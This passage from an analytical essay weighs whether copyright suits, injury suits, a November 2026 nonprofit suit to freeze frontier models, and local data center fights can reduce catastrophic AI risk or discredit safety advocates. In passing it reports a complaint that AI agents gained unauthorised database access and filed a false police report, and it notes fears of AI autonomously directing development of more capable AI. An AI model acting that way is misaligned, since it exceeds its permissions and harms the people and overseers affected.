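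Only the piracy claim was left for trial, but the potential damages were very large. Alsup let the three writers represent a class of other copyright owners, and the law sets damages at $750 to $150,000 per infringed work. Lieff Cabraser's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025), an announcement from the writers' lawyers, estimated about 500,000 works and payments of about $3,000 each. A jury could in theory have awarded $75 billion for that many works. The $1.5 billion settlement was one-fiftieth of that and four times the ordinary minimum.

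*Anthropic proposed final settlement*, a court filing from March 2026, lists the main terms on its contents page. Anthropic can't recover any unclaimed money from the fund. The authors give up only past claims, and none about what Claude writes, so they could sue again over later training or Claude's output. The terms also include "substantial prospective relief", meaning future obligations, chiefly Anthropic's agreement to destroy the pirated files.

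The settlement with the writers did not require Anthropic to delete a model, retrain one or stop training. Anthropic can go on buying and scanning books, as it was already doing before the writers sued. At $10 each, half a million second-hand books would cost $5 million, plus the scanning. Three days before the lawyers announced the settlement terms, Anthropic had announced $13 billion in new investment. The writers were wronged and received a real remedy, but buying books instead of stealing them does not make a model trained on them any less dangerous.

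Other authors may still win more than this. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) describes combined cases in Manhattan, including suits by the Authors Guild and the New York Times. In September the parties asked Judge Sidney Stein to decide without a trial whether training on copyrighted work is fair use, and on 6 November he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that the judge in the music publishers' suit over song lyrics in California called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery". Her concern was partly that she couldn't get clear answers about which kinds of output were at issue.

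The Times has asked for the destruction of models that incorporate its articles, which would reach an actual AI system. But OpenAI could then train a replacement on text that it had licensed, written itself or found out of copyright, and the replacement might be more capable than the original. Such a ruling would hurt most if rights holders refused to license their work, though many have been willing to. For example, Taylor & Francis, an academic publisher whose journals cover biology and chemistry, gave Microsoft access to its material under a deal announced in 2024. Safety advocates worry about models with too much knowledge of pathogens, and copyright law lets publishers license material that contains this knowledge.

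### What Character.AI changed after *Garcia*

An injury suit concerns what an AI product does to people, so it starts closer to what safety advocates fear than a copyright suit over books does. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in Florida in February 2024 after months of talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app that lets users converse with invented characters. That October she sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google, which had hired the founders and licensed the company's technology. She alleged in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* that the app was defectively designed, that its makers had failed to warn parents, and that it had drawn her son into an emotional and sexualised dependence on a character.

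The companies asked the federal court to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims continue. She wasn't prepared to treat the output as protected speech at that stage. She also accepted that the app could be a product under product liability law where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas expressed in the conversations. In January 2026 Garcia and the companies told the court they had agreed to settle. They didn't publish the terms, and no jury decided whether the app had caused the death.

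Character Technologies changed the app considerably during the case. When Garcia sued, it announced a pop-up that would direct users who mentioned self-harm to a crisis line. That December it introduced a more restrictive model for teenagers. In October 2025 it said it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters, and it did so the following month.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to Garcia. Other families had sued by then, the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into companion chatbots, and California had passed a law on them. Garcia had also testified to the Senate. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) describes advocates who saw an urgent need to act on chatbots while proposals for new laws met opposition from across the political spectrum. Lawsuits probably put some pressure on the company that Congress hadn't.

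The ban on open-ended chat may help teenagers at risk a great deal, but it does almost nothing to reduce the risk of extinction. Character Technologies had by then given up its founders' ambition of building human-level AI and become an entertainment company. Even if Garcia had forced it to close, the frontier developers would have gone on as before.

Claims against frontier developers can have equally narrow remedies. Michigan Public (2026) reported on a suit over sexual images made with AI, including about 7,000 that a man allegedly generated of his adult stepdaughter using Grok, the chatbot from Musk's AI company. The plaintiffs want money and more effective guardrails against exploitative and abusive images. If they got both and the guardrails worked perfectly, Grok could no longer make such images. That would spare many people serious harm, but it would not change Grok's ability to find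 security flaws in a bank's software.

A remedy that changes how a company decides to release a model could do more to affect the systems that safety advocates fear. The Raines allege that OpenAI shortened its safety testing, and a company that lost on that point might test for longer. Testing for one danger sometimes uncovers another. But the company's lawyers will want the tests to cover harms it might be sued for, and families can't sue over a pandemic before it happens.

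Product liability also doesn't reach a company that trains a very capable model and uses it only internally, because the company has sold nothing and injured no customer. Many safety advocates especially fear this situation, because the company might use the model to develop a still more capable one before anyone outside knows that the first exists.

### Delay, cost and documents

People who favour these fights can accept most of this and still think the test is too strict, because no single permit or lawsuit is supposed to remove the danger. Brookings counts dozens of projects, worth billions, that local opposition has blocked or delayed. A company that needs two sites and loses one week at the first and three at the second has lost a month in total. Remmelt Ellen's argument for copyright suits depends on this kind of accumulation, in which many different groups each restrict something the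 companies need.

Delays add up only if they affect the same thing, so ten delayed inference sites in ten states don't necessarily postpone a training run in an eleventh. A separate Brookings commentary warns that moratoriums "will not slow the national momentum" behind projects already under way, which will train the next models. The case that delays add up is stronger for electricity, since a shortage of grid connections or turbines can hold up every developer at once.

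A company that lost many copyright suits would have less to spend on chips. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI Hit With Copyright Suit from Writers* (2025) reported that a group of writers, including the journalist John Carreyrou, sued six AI companies in December 2025. If a jury awarded the maximum against all six, one book would bring its author $900,000. But large bills can also drive out small companies and leave the field to the few that can pay, which are the ones training frontier models. Whether a given cost slows them depends on whether investors keep covering it, as they did for Anthropic.

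The best of these replies is that lawsuits can expose internal documents. In discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant evidence, a company has to produce records that no journalist or legislator has seen. Discovery in *Bartz* showed which pirate libraries Anthropic had used, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called the trouble of acquiring books lawfully a "slog". An injury suit could produce messages about why a company released a model early, or what its testers had warned it about. Legislators could use such records even if the plaintiff lost.

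However, a judge orders a company to hand over only records relevant to the claim. In a copyright case, those records are about books. The records in a case like the Raines' would be more useful to a safety advocate, but the parties often agree to keep sensitive records confidential, and a settlement can end the case before a jury sees them, as happened in Garcia's.

### The suit of November 2026

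On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups sued directly over the danger that safety advocates fear. They asked the San Francisco Superior Court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceXSI from developing or deploying new AI models. The complaint refers to products "that could kill us all", according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026).

The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, a consumer group; Heat Initiative, which works on children's safety online; Irreplaceable Education Fund; and the Alliance for Secure AI. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance, is the former Tea Party organiser who had suggested Amy Kremer to the Center for AI Safety. This time he could make the safety argument himself instead of finding someone with a different complaint. He said that AI executives admit they "cannot reliably control" the technology. Public Citizen's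 *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026) mentions bioweapons and cyberattacks in its headline.

EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) describes two orders the groups want. One would bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best they had on the day of the complaint. The other would forbid them to let AI systems autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable ones. The second order would apply to a company's internal work, which product liability can't cover.

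By this test, a complete win for the plaintiffs in this suit would remove much more of what safety advocates fear than the destruction of Anthropic's pirated books did. The five companies could not build the next, more dangerous model in any state, because an order against a company binds it wherever it keeps its computers. They could still run their present models, though, and the complaint blames existing AI agents for unauthorised access to databases and a false report to the Philadelphia police. Developers the groups didn't sue, including every Chinese one, could also carry on and might overtake the five.

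California's Unfair Competition Law makes this possible, at least in principle. It forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and it lets a plaintiff sue over a violation of another law as unfair competition. The groups allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with people's use of property such as computer systems. These allegations closely resemble California's definition of a nuisance, a very old legal wrong that covers anything from a foul-smelling tannery to a blocked road. The plaintiffs can compare a dangerous model to the tannery without waiting for Congress to pass an AI law.

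A private plaintiff under this law can't collect damages, but it can ask a court to order the defendant to stop and to return money taken from the plaintiff. This makes the case harder to settle with money than *Bartz*, because there is no large fund to divide, although the plaintiffs could still settle for promises about testing.

The groups also have to show standing, the right to bring the case. California voters tightened the rule in 2004, after lawyers used the statute to extract settlements from small businesses on behalf of people who had lost nothing. Private plaintiffs must now have lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. The four groups say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the harms the models could cause. EconoTimes reports this claim specifically for Irreplaceable.

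This argument has some precedent in California. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023), the state's Supreme Court held that a doctors' association could sue because its staff had spent time responding to an insurer's policy. Time spent merely preparing for the lawsuit would not have counted. Federal courts have become less willing to accept this kind of argument, which may be one reason the groups chose a state court. The companies can reply that the Alliance for Secure AI exists to warn people about AI, so its staff were only doing their jobs. Irreplaceable may be in a stronger position if it really had other plans.

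Winning on the merits looks harder than establishing standing. No statute forbids a company to train a more capable model. California passed a law on frontier AI in 2025, but it mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The companies will probably argue that the legislature considered the danger and decided to require disclosure, and that a judge shouldn't use a general law on business practices to impose a ban. The plaintiffs can answer that a law requiring companies to report on a danger doesn't give them permission to create it.

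California judges can also refuse relief under this statute if granting it would require them to settle complex economic policy or do a regulator's job. This request arguably would require both. Someone would have to decide whether a new model that is better at chemistry and worse at writing is "more capable" than the old one, and keep making such decisions as the companies modified their systems. The defendants can add that the White House is already handling the matter through its Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed in September and which calls for outside safety checks. But the accord has no sanctions or mandatory timeline, so the plaintiffs can cite it as evidence that nobody is handling the matter.

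Finally, the plaintiffs have to connect the harm that has already happened with the harm they want to prevent. When an agent hacks a database, it injures a definite victim, and a judge can understand that harm. But the usual remedy is to secure the agents responsible, and halting every more capable model goes much further. To justify a halt, the plaintiffs need evidence that the next models will be worse and that nothing milder would protect the public. The executives' own warnings help them, though a company can say that it gave those warnings in support of careful development and that its rivals will be less careful.

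Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* describes an earlier lawsuit that asked for much less. The plaintiff wanted a federal court to hold the company to safety standards it had publicly endorsed and to protect Hawaii's cultural and natural resources. A judge could write such an order more easily because OpenAI had already endorsed the standards. But the order would leave more of the danger, because OpenAI could keep building more capable models as long as it complied.

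The companies didn't immediately respond to the Associated Press when the groups sued in November. Five days later, *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies* (Dino, 2026) described the halt as something the groups were still seeking, and no court appears to have ruled on it by early December. California gives defendants 30 days to respond after they receive the papers, so the companies' first formal answers weren't due before mid-December.

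## Whether the tactic discredits warnings about AI

A fight that delays AI by only a week could still be worth joining if it did safety advocates no harm. Andy Masley and the LessWrong critic of Sanders's bill expect such fights to damage advocates' credibility, which they need for everything else they ask of the public. The tactic could backfire in four ways. Residents may learn an advocate's real reason for attending a permit hearing and stop believing her warnings about extinction. Voters may come to associate AI safety with a party or movement they dislike. Campaigns against data centers may use up attention and political support that would otherwise have gone to rules for frontier models. Legislators may also tire of seeing an environmental law used for other purposes and weaken it for everyone, which would harm the environmental cause.

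Nobody seems to have run an experiment on how people react when an AI safety advocate is caught pretending to care about water use, so most of the evidence comes from advocacy for other causes.

### When listeners learn the motive

The closest experiment concerns front groups, organisations that a sponsor uses to campaign under a misleading name. Pfau, Haigh and colleagues (2007), in *The Influence of Corporate Front-Group Stealth Campaigns*, used three real groups, including the National Wetlands Coalition, which opposed limits on developing wetlands. They recruited 204 American students who favoured government action on at least one of the groups' issues, and questioned them over four weeks. In the third week, each student read a press release from one of the groups. In the fourth, each read a news story that revealed the group's aims and named a corporate sponsor, such as ExxonMobil.

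On a seven-point scale, the students' support for government action fell from 5.57 to 5.31 after the press release, so the disguise worked. Support went back up to 5.52 after the news story, but trust did not recover. The front groups' credibility rose from 4.78 to 5.15 after the press release, then dropped to 4.18 after the news story. The sponsors' credibility started at 5.15, hardly changed after the press release, and ended at 4.63. Both losses are close to 0.5 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary), which psychologists conventionally call a medium effect.

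The sponsors therefore ended up less trusted than if they had done nothing, and they changed almost no one's opinion. If Helen's neighbours reacted the same way to news of a secret donor, their opinion of the aquifer would end up about where it began, and most of the harm would be to the donor's reputation.

The National Wetlands Coalition wanted roughly the opposite of what its name suggested, whereas a donor who pays to protect a town's wells does want them protected, if only because that stops the data center. Neighbours might forgive her more easily. The experiment also had no comparison group that never read the news story, and more than half of the students had read a general warning about front groups two weeks earlier. Pfau and colleagues asked whether students trusted the sponsor, but Masley worries about whether people would believe what the sponsor told them next about another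 subject.

Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) tested something closer to his worry in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*. They gave 439 students, and then 199 adults from across the United States, a series of unfamiliar scientific claims, such as that a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. After some claims, participants also read something discrediting about the research or the scientist. Reading about a conflict of interest, such as that the foot powder's maker had paid the scientist for years, lowered belief in the claim about as much as reading about a flaw in the study itself. The conflict of interest lowered belief by 0.41 standard deviations among the students and 0.58 among the adults, and the flaw lowered it by 0.44 and 0.39.

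Another of the attacks is closer to what Masley predicted. Reading that the scientist had made up data in an earlier paper reduced participants' belief in the new claim by 0.58 and 0.65, even though nobody had questioned the new research. A reputation for sloppy work had almost no effect. If people judge safety advocates the same way, an advocate who knowingly repeats a false water figure may lose much of her audience for everything else she says, though getting the figure wrong by accident may do her little harm.

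Barnes and colleagues deliberately used claims that participants would have no opinion about. Many people already have an opinion about whether AI could kill everyone, and one embarrassing story may not change it much. The conflict of interest in the experiment was also financial, whereas an advocate who hides her fear of a catastrophe isn't hiding a profit. It is hard to guess whether listeners would find that more forgivable or just stranger. Participants answered straight away, so the experiment didn't measure how long the suspicion lasts.

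*The Consequences of Astroturf Lobbying for Trust and Authenticity* (Lock and Seele, 2017) describes a smaller experiment on astroturfing itself. Before a Swiss referendum on executive pay, a job agency had recruited students to pose online as critical citizens. Business students in Germany read about either this campaign or an invented grassroots version of it. Those who read about the astroturf campaign trusted the organisation behind it less than the others trusted the grassroots one. However, only 82 students gave usable answers, and they had a low opinion of the grassroots version too.

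Helen could avoid being caught by telling her neighbours everything at the start, but that can also make them trust her less. *Values in environmental research* describes two experiments in which scientists openly stated their values before giving a conclusion about BPA, a chemical used in plastics. In the first, people generally trusted a scientist less if the conclusion fitted the values, presumably because they suspected the values had produced it. In the second, this happened in only one of four groups. If Helen says she fears AI and then asks for the permit to be refused, her neighbours may discount her reading of the water figures.

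Open campaigning appears to do little damage to a researcher's credibility, however. Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*, showed 491 Americans two climate researchers, one who attended rallies and wrote to politicians and one who gave public lectures. Participants thought the activist slightly less competent, by 0.15 standard deviations, and slightly more hypocritical, but agreed with both about equally. The experiments are too different for an exact comparison, but the damage from open campaigning looks several times smaller than the damage from an exposed deception.

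### Whether AI safety has become partisan

An advocate who hides nothing can still discredit other people on her side. In their second experiment, Thürmer and colleagues described one scientist who had been arrested for trying to block freight trains and another who had organised a lecture series. The 636 participants rated the credibility of the arrested scientist's findings at 6.71 out of 10, compared with 8.15 for the other scientist's. Reading about the arrest also lowered their trust in other scientists in the same field by 0.25 standard deviations, about half the loss to the arrested scientist's own credibility. Each participant read about both scientists, which may have exaggerated the contrast. Still, if an AI researcher chained herself to a bulldozer, people would probably trust her colleagues less too.

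The LessWrong critic feared, more specifically, that Republicans would come to see AI safety as left-wing environmentalism. Polls from 2025 show little sign of this. The Pew Research Center found that 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. In a Gallup survey, 79 percent of Republicans and 88 percent of Democrats wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if that meant developing AI more slowly. The parties differed more on whether they trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Pew found that 54 percent of Republicans did, compared with 36 percent of Democrats, perhaps because a Republican was president.

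Data centers divide the parties a little more than AI safety does. In several national polls in 2026, Democrats were roughly 10 to 20 points more hostile to them than Republicans, depending on the question. But Gallup found that 71 percent of all adults opposed having one in their area, so even with a gap of that size, most Republicans are opposed. By comparison, Pew found a gap of nearly 50 points in 2024 over whether climate change, the example that worries many safety advocates, should be a top priority.

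State legislators have not split cleanly along party lines either. Morgan Scarboro of MultiState, a government relations firm that tracks their bills, sees "no clear partisan divide" on data centers and calls the alliances on the issue extremely strange, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers*. Among national politicians who want strict controls on AI models, Democrats are more prominent, though the Trump loyalists who signed the Humans First letter in May asked for much the same controls.

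Sanders's bill may still have done harm. The 2025 polls came before the bill, so they show only that AI safety wasn't partisan when he announced it. To find out whether the bill changed that, a pollster would have to repeat the question about safety rules and see whether Republican support had fallen. Even a fall might be due more to the Trump administration's attacks on effective altruism, which began later in the year, than to the data center bill.

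### Whether data centers crowd out frontier models

Critics of safety advocates have long raised a related worry in the opposite direction, that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in total, mostly Americans. One group read five news headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity, another read five about its present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. In the first experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second, they rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter, and in the third they rated all of these.

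The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't reliably reduce concern about present harms. That concern rose slightly in the first experiment. In the second, people rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the result was of borderline statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. The third and largest experiment didn't reproduce the drop. In all conditions, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

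Safety advocates have welcomed this result. The LessWrong essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites it to argue that one worry about AI tends to reinforce another. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from other evidence. It finds that attention to AI's immediate harms has held steady or grown while people discussed extinction.

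But Masley worries that talk of water will displace talk of extinction. A familiar harm like a high electricity bill could easily distract people from a strange and distant one, even if the reverse isn't true. The experiments also used harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs, which come from what AI does. Someone who worries that AI will take her job has some reason to think it is powerful, but worrying about cooling water gives her no such reason, and Masley thinks she may conclude that AI is merely wasteful.

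Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that concern about AI rises when people hear about nearby harms, such as lost jobs and damage to relationships or mental health. The researchers, most of whom come from advocacy groups, think campaigns centred on extinction have failed to keep people involved. Their result is encouraging for PauseAI's campaign about jobs, but it doesn't show that people who start with a nearby harm go on to take extinction seriously, or that warnings about water use raise concern as much as warnings about jobs.

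An experiment on headlines also can't show how legislators will use their limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, makes this point about Hoes and Gilardi, whose result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Masley's two candidates, one who bans data centers and one who regulates models, are competing for that kind of attention.

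New York has both kinds of measure, which shows that one doesn't rule out the other. In December 2025 Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act, which requires the developers of the largest models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Seven months later, working with the same legislature, she paused permits for large data centers.

But Masley predicts that a politician who has already acted against data centers will feel less need to regulate models. New York regulated models first, so it can't test his prediction, and neither can the experiments. The data center fight also can't explain why the RAISE Act came out weaker than its supporters had hoped. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated that ban away before she signed the act, more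 than six months before her moratorium. A better test will come if legislators try to restore the ban now that she can point to the moratorium.

Sanders introduced his moratorium bill in Congress in March 2026, but it never passed. By 4 December, members had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would each set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. The SAFE AI draft has one Republican backer. Nine months of argument about data centers evidently didn't stop politicians from proposing to regulate models, and may have encouraged them. But none of the three proposals is law, and because the moratorium never passed, no member of Congress has been able to say that it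 already dealt with the problem.

### California's environmental review law

California's experience suggests how the harm could also fall on people who never wanted to slow AI. The hotel owner Stephen Nourmand used the California Environmental Quality Act of 1970 against a rival's projects. The law requires public agencies to study a project's environmental effects and reduce them where feasible. Almost anyone can sue to enforce it, which has made it useful to people with other aims.

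Construction unions have used this tactic too. In 2009 the New York Times reported on a union coalition's response to two proposed solar power plants. The coalition demanded that Ausra, which had refused to use only union workers, study its plant's effects on the short-nosed kangaroo rat and a species of hawk. BrightSource planned a bigger plant that would affect the threatened desert tortoise, but it had promised to hire union-friendly contractors, and the coalition urged officials to approve it quickly. The coalition closely resembles the Helen who would have stayed home for the brewery, though the kangaroo rat may still have needed protecting.

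People disagree about how common such cases are. The law firm Holland & Knight, which represents developers, studied three years of lawsuits under the act and found that individuals or local associations had filed 64 percent of them, and that most of these plaintiffs had no earlier record of environmental work. Someone who has never campaigned before may well have a sincere objection to a tower next door. A 2016 study for the Rose Foundation, an environmental grantmaker, found an average of 195 lawsuits a year, affecting fewer than one in a hundred of the projects that went through review. Developers reply that the threat of a suit changes many projects that never reach court.

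On 30 June 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that narrowed the act considerably. One exempts most new housing in built-up areas on sites of up to 20 acres, if it meets local planning rules and avoids sensitive land. The other exempts projects including child care centers, rural health clinics and advanced factories on industrial land. Environmental groups particularly objected to the exemption for factories.

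Unions and rivals who abused the law gave reformers some of their best stories, but California also had a severe housing shortage, and a sincere lawsuit can delay a block of flats for as long as an insincere one. Newsom was under pressure to bring down housing costs and would have had a reason to act even if every plaintiff had wanted only to protect the environment. The unions didn't lose everything, because the housing exemption sets labour standards for buildings taller than 85 feet.

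A narrower change shows a clearer link between a lawsuit and its consequences. In 2023 a California appeals court ruled for neighbours who wanted the University of California to study student noise before building housing in Berkeley. Within months legislators had changed the act so that noise from residents no longer counts as an environmental effect of housing. The neighbours' complaint about noise was probably sincere, but legislators were reacting to what the lawsuit blocked, regardless of why the neighbours had sued.

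If the same is true of data centers, the danger to environmental law comes mainly from stopping them, and a safety advocate's hidden motive adds only a little. In July 2025, before the first national call for a moratorium, President Trump had already ordered federal agencies to speed up environmental reviews of large data centers and look for categories of project they could exempt. A campaign that blocks more data centers may give other officials a reason to do the same. The farmers, unlike Helen, the donor three states away, would then lose a protection they might need against the next brewery.

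### What an extreme demand can gain

Sanders's bill might also help people who want something milder. Sociologists call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank, and they disagree about whether it makes moderates look reasonable by comparison or makes the whole movement look mad. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this on 2,772 people in two online experiments, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants read about a group whose demands and methods were each either moderate or radical, and then about a moderate group that was the same for everyone.

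In the climate experiment, radical methods slightly increased support for the moderate group. Support was 73 out of 100 among people who had just read about activists damaging property and throwing stones at oil company employees' cars, and 69 among those who had read about peaceful marches, a difference of about 0.14 standard deviations. People who read about the radical methods also saw the moderate group as less radical and identified with it more.

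Radical demands had no such effect. People who read about a group that wanted to end all use of fossil fuels within a year supported the moderate group no more than people who read about one that wanted a 15-year phase-out. In the animal rights experiment, a radical demand made people identify a little more with the moderate group but didn't raise their support for it. The radical groups lost a lot of support in both experiments, whether their demands or their methods were extreme.

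These results give little reason to hope that Sanders will make licensing of frontier models look sensible to voters. His demand is extreme, but he is pursuing it by introducing a bill, which is about the most ordinary method for a senator. Violence and vandalism did help moderates, but a few points of support wouldn't justify them. Simpson and colleagues also warn that their design favoured moderates, because participants read about the two groups one after the other. If weeks had passed between the two readings, people might have remembered only that climate activists throw stones, and the moderates might have lost trust, as the arrested scientist's colleagues did.

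A threat can work without changing what the public thinks is reasonable. In March 2026 the White House proposed limited federal rules for AI that would stop states from passing their own. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Public First Action, an AI safeguards group that Anthropic helps to fund, told the Washington Post that relying so heavily on this plan was risky: "If they don't get that, plan B is Bernie [Sanders] at the moment." The administration and its industry allies might accept moderate safeguards to avoid something they like much less.

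Carson's argument depends on the industry believing that Sanders, or someone like him, could win. The same article called Sanders's bill "all but certain to fail", which makes it a weak threat. Carson also has an interest in presenting his own proposals as the moderate choice. His argument has become somewhat stronger since March, because states and towns have shown they will stop data centers without waiting for Congress.

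So far the industry has mostly made concessions on the complaints that residents actually make. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* describes a campaign by Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of the super PAC Leading the Future, which had about $50 million in cash. The campaign started in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. The group cites Texas as a model, even though Governor Abbott had paused new grid connections there, and it supports making companies pay for the power and infrastructure they use. Chris Lehane of OpenAI told Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen that companies have to "answer the mail" on electricity and water. VandeHei and Allen (2026) also report in *Behind the Curtain* that Meta planned to spend $1 billion on a fund to benefit teachers, police and fire departments in communities with its data centers.

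These concessions are real, and residents have reason to be pleased with them. But like the offer of recycled wastewater to Helen's neighbours, they include nothing about testing models or limiting what AI can do. If companies can placate most of the opposition this way, Sanders is no longer a plausible fallback. The backlash has improved safety advocates' bargaining position, but it has also brought them a richer opponent, since Build American AI started a second super PAC to support candidates who agree with it and oppose those who don't.

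### The midterm elections

The campaigns for governor in Pennsylvania and Wisconsin before the November 2026 elections are hard to reconcile with the fear that opposing data centers would mark a politician as left-wing. In Pennsylvania, Governor Josh Shapiro, a Democrat, had boasted in 2025 about a $20 billion investment by Amazon in AI infrastructure. His Republican opponent campaigned on a halt to data center development, and in August Shapiro imposed strict new requirements on developers. In Wisconsin, the Republican candidate, Tom Tiffany, attacked a Democrat for being too friendly to data centers.

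In Ohio the parties split as the LessWrong critic would have expected. The Republicans' Senate campaign committee warned AI companies in a private memo that Democrats were using data centers against Senator Jon Husted. *Leaked Memo Shows Republicans Are Terrified of the Backlash* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the committee's prediction that if Husted lost and data centers got the blame, politicians elsewhere would "not go near the next one". The committee was also asking the companies to repair their image, so it had a reason to sound alarmed.

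Campaign strategists' fears are better evidence of what politicians believe than of why people vote as they do. Ohio voters were choosing between two candidates who differed on taxes, abortion and the president, so no result in that race could show how much data centers affected the vote. The local referenda are clearer evidence because they were about data centers alone, and voters turned down construction in almost all of them. But even those results don't show whether voters think AI might kill everyone, or whether they trust the people who say so.

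The results therefore don't show whether the tactic discredits warnings about AI. One kind of backfire does seem less likely, because voters who reject data centers by such margins are unlikely to punish a safety advocate for agreeing with them. She could still lose their trust later if they learned she had deceived them about her reasons, or if she warned them of a larger danger and they thought stopping the data center had been enough.
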